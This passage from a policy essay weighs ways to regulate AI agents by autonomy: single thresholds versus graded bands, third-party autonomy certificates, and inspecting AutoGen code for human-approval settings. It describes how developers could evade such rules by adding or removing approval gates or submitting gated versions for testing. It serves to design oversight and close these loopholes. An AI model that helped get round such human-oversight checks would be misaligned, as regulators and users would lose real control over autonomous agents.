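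This is a strong objection to a rule that restricts only agents needing no human involvement. It is a weaker objection to a pass/fail rule with automatic approval, because the L4 agent would then pass the same tasks as the L5 agent and fall on the same side of the line. So the example mainly supports measuring the right thing, and does not by itself show that a law needs several bands. A single line also still requires a choice of k. With a line at 50 per cent, A would be above it and B below it at k = 0, but both would be above it at k = 1.

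The better argument for bands is that they lower the stakes at each threshold. Under a pass/fail rule, all of a developer's duties begin at a single threshold, so a developer whose agent is near it gains a great deal from a small manipulation of the intervention rate. With bands, the same manipulation might only spare the developer from having to keep logs.

Combining a single cutoff with graded duties may work best. A company has to know in advance whether it needs permission to release an agent, which favours a single cutoff for that duty. Registration and logging could start at lower scores, because wrongly requiring a developer to keep logs does much less harm than wrongly blocking or allowing a release.

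### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy, from L1 to L5, at which an agent can operate. It would apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher.
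2. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
3. If the tests support the argument, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise the developer has to revise the agent or the argument.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where other developers and agents can read it.
5. If the agent's components or its environment change, the developer applies again. Minor changes could get a faster review.

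A certificate could help evaluators decide what to examine. At L4 and L5 they might concentrate on how well the agent plans long tasks, and at L2 and L3 on how it decides when to consult its user. A certificate could also help developers who combine several agents. If all the agents are at L1, each will wait for somebody to give it work, while a group of L5 agents may communicate so little that people find the group hard to steer or audit.

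However, the certificate has the wrong default for a law that restricts autonomous agents. The developer has to show that its agent operates at or below a certain level of autonomy, and it can do this by adding approval gates. The certificate would be accurate for the agent as sold, but a user who removed the gates would have a more autonomous agent and probably wouldn't apply for a new certificate. A regulator could address this by also requiring a test with automatic approval and printing both results on the certificate.

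The definition of a user creates another gap. Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow the user to be another AI agent, which makes sense for their purpose because agents increasingly give work to each other. But an agent that consults a second agent before every decision could then get an L3 certificate even if no human ever took part. A law about human involvement would need to count human users separately from AI users.

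Frequent updates would also make certification burdensome. When Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it changed who approves the agent's actions. A change like that would presumably require a new certificate even if the model stayed the same. An annual licence would miss such changes, but a full test after every update could be too slow for companies that release updates every week.

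### Inspecting the code instead of running the agent

All these rules require running the agent, often hundreds of times and sometimes on dangerous tasks. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose reading the agent's code instead. They examine the software that routes the model's inputs and outputs and determines when a person can respond.

They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how it coordinates its agents, whether it consults people and how well people can observe it. To score human involvement, they mostly looked at a single AutoGen setting.

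| Value of the setting | What the agent does | Autonomy score | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Asks for human input after every step | Lower | 2 |
| Terminate, or a mixture | Consults the user about when to stop | Middle | 1 |
| Never | Does not wait for human input once it has started | Higher | 7 |

Code inspection is safe and takes few resources because it doesn't require running the agent. Evaluators can use it early in development, or on far more agents than they could practically test. Cihon and colleagues found that application developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. A regulator might therefore influence many products at once by persuading the makers of a few popular frameworks to choose safer defaults.

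The three researchers agreed fairly well about human involvement, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.65. They agreed much less about what actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen. All these figures are rough because there were only ten applications.

The setting can also be misleading. Even when it is "always", an agent may continue by itself after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. An application may have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions require approval, and their three-step scale does not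 capture this.

More basically, the code shows when an agent will consult a person, but not whether it needs to. Two agents can have identical settings even if, without a person's answers, one would succeed and the other would fail every time. A rule based on the help an agent needs therefore still requires test runs. Code inspection also requires access to the code, which companies rarely publish for commercial agents.

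It could still make the reversed incentives easier to manage. An inspector can find every gate before the test, so the evaluator knows what to approve automatically. The inspector can also see how much work it would take to remove the gates, which in AutoGen may mean changing one word from "always" to "never". The inspector could also compare the version submitted for testing with the one the developer's staff use. If the staff version does the same work without gates, the gates in the submitted version are probably there for the regulator.
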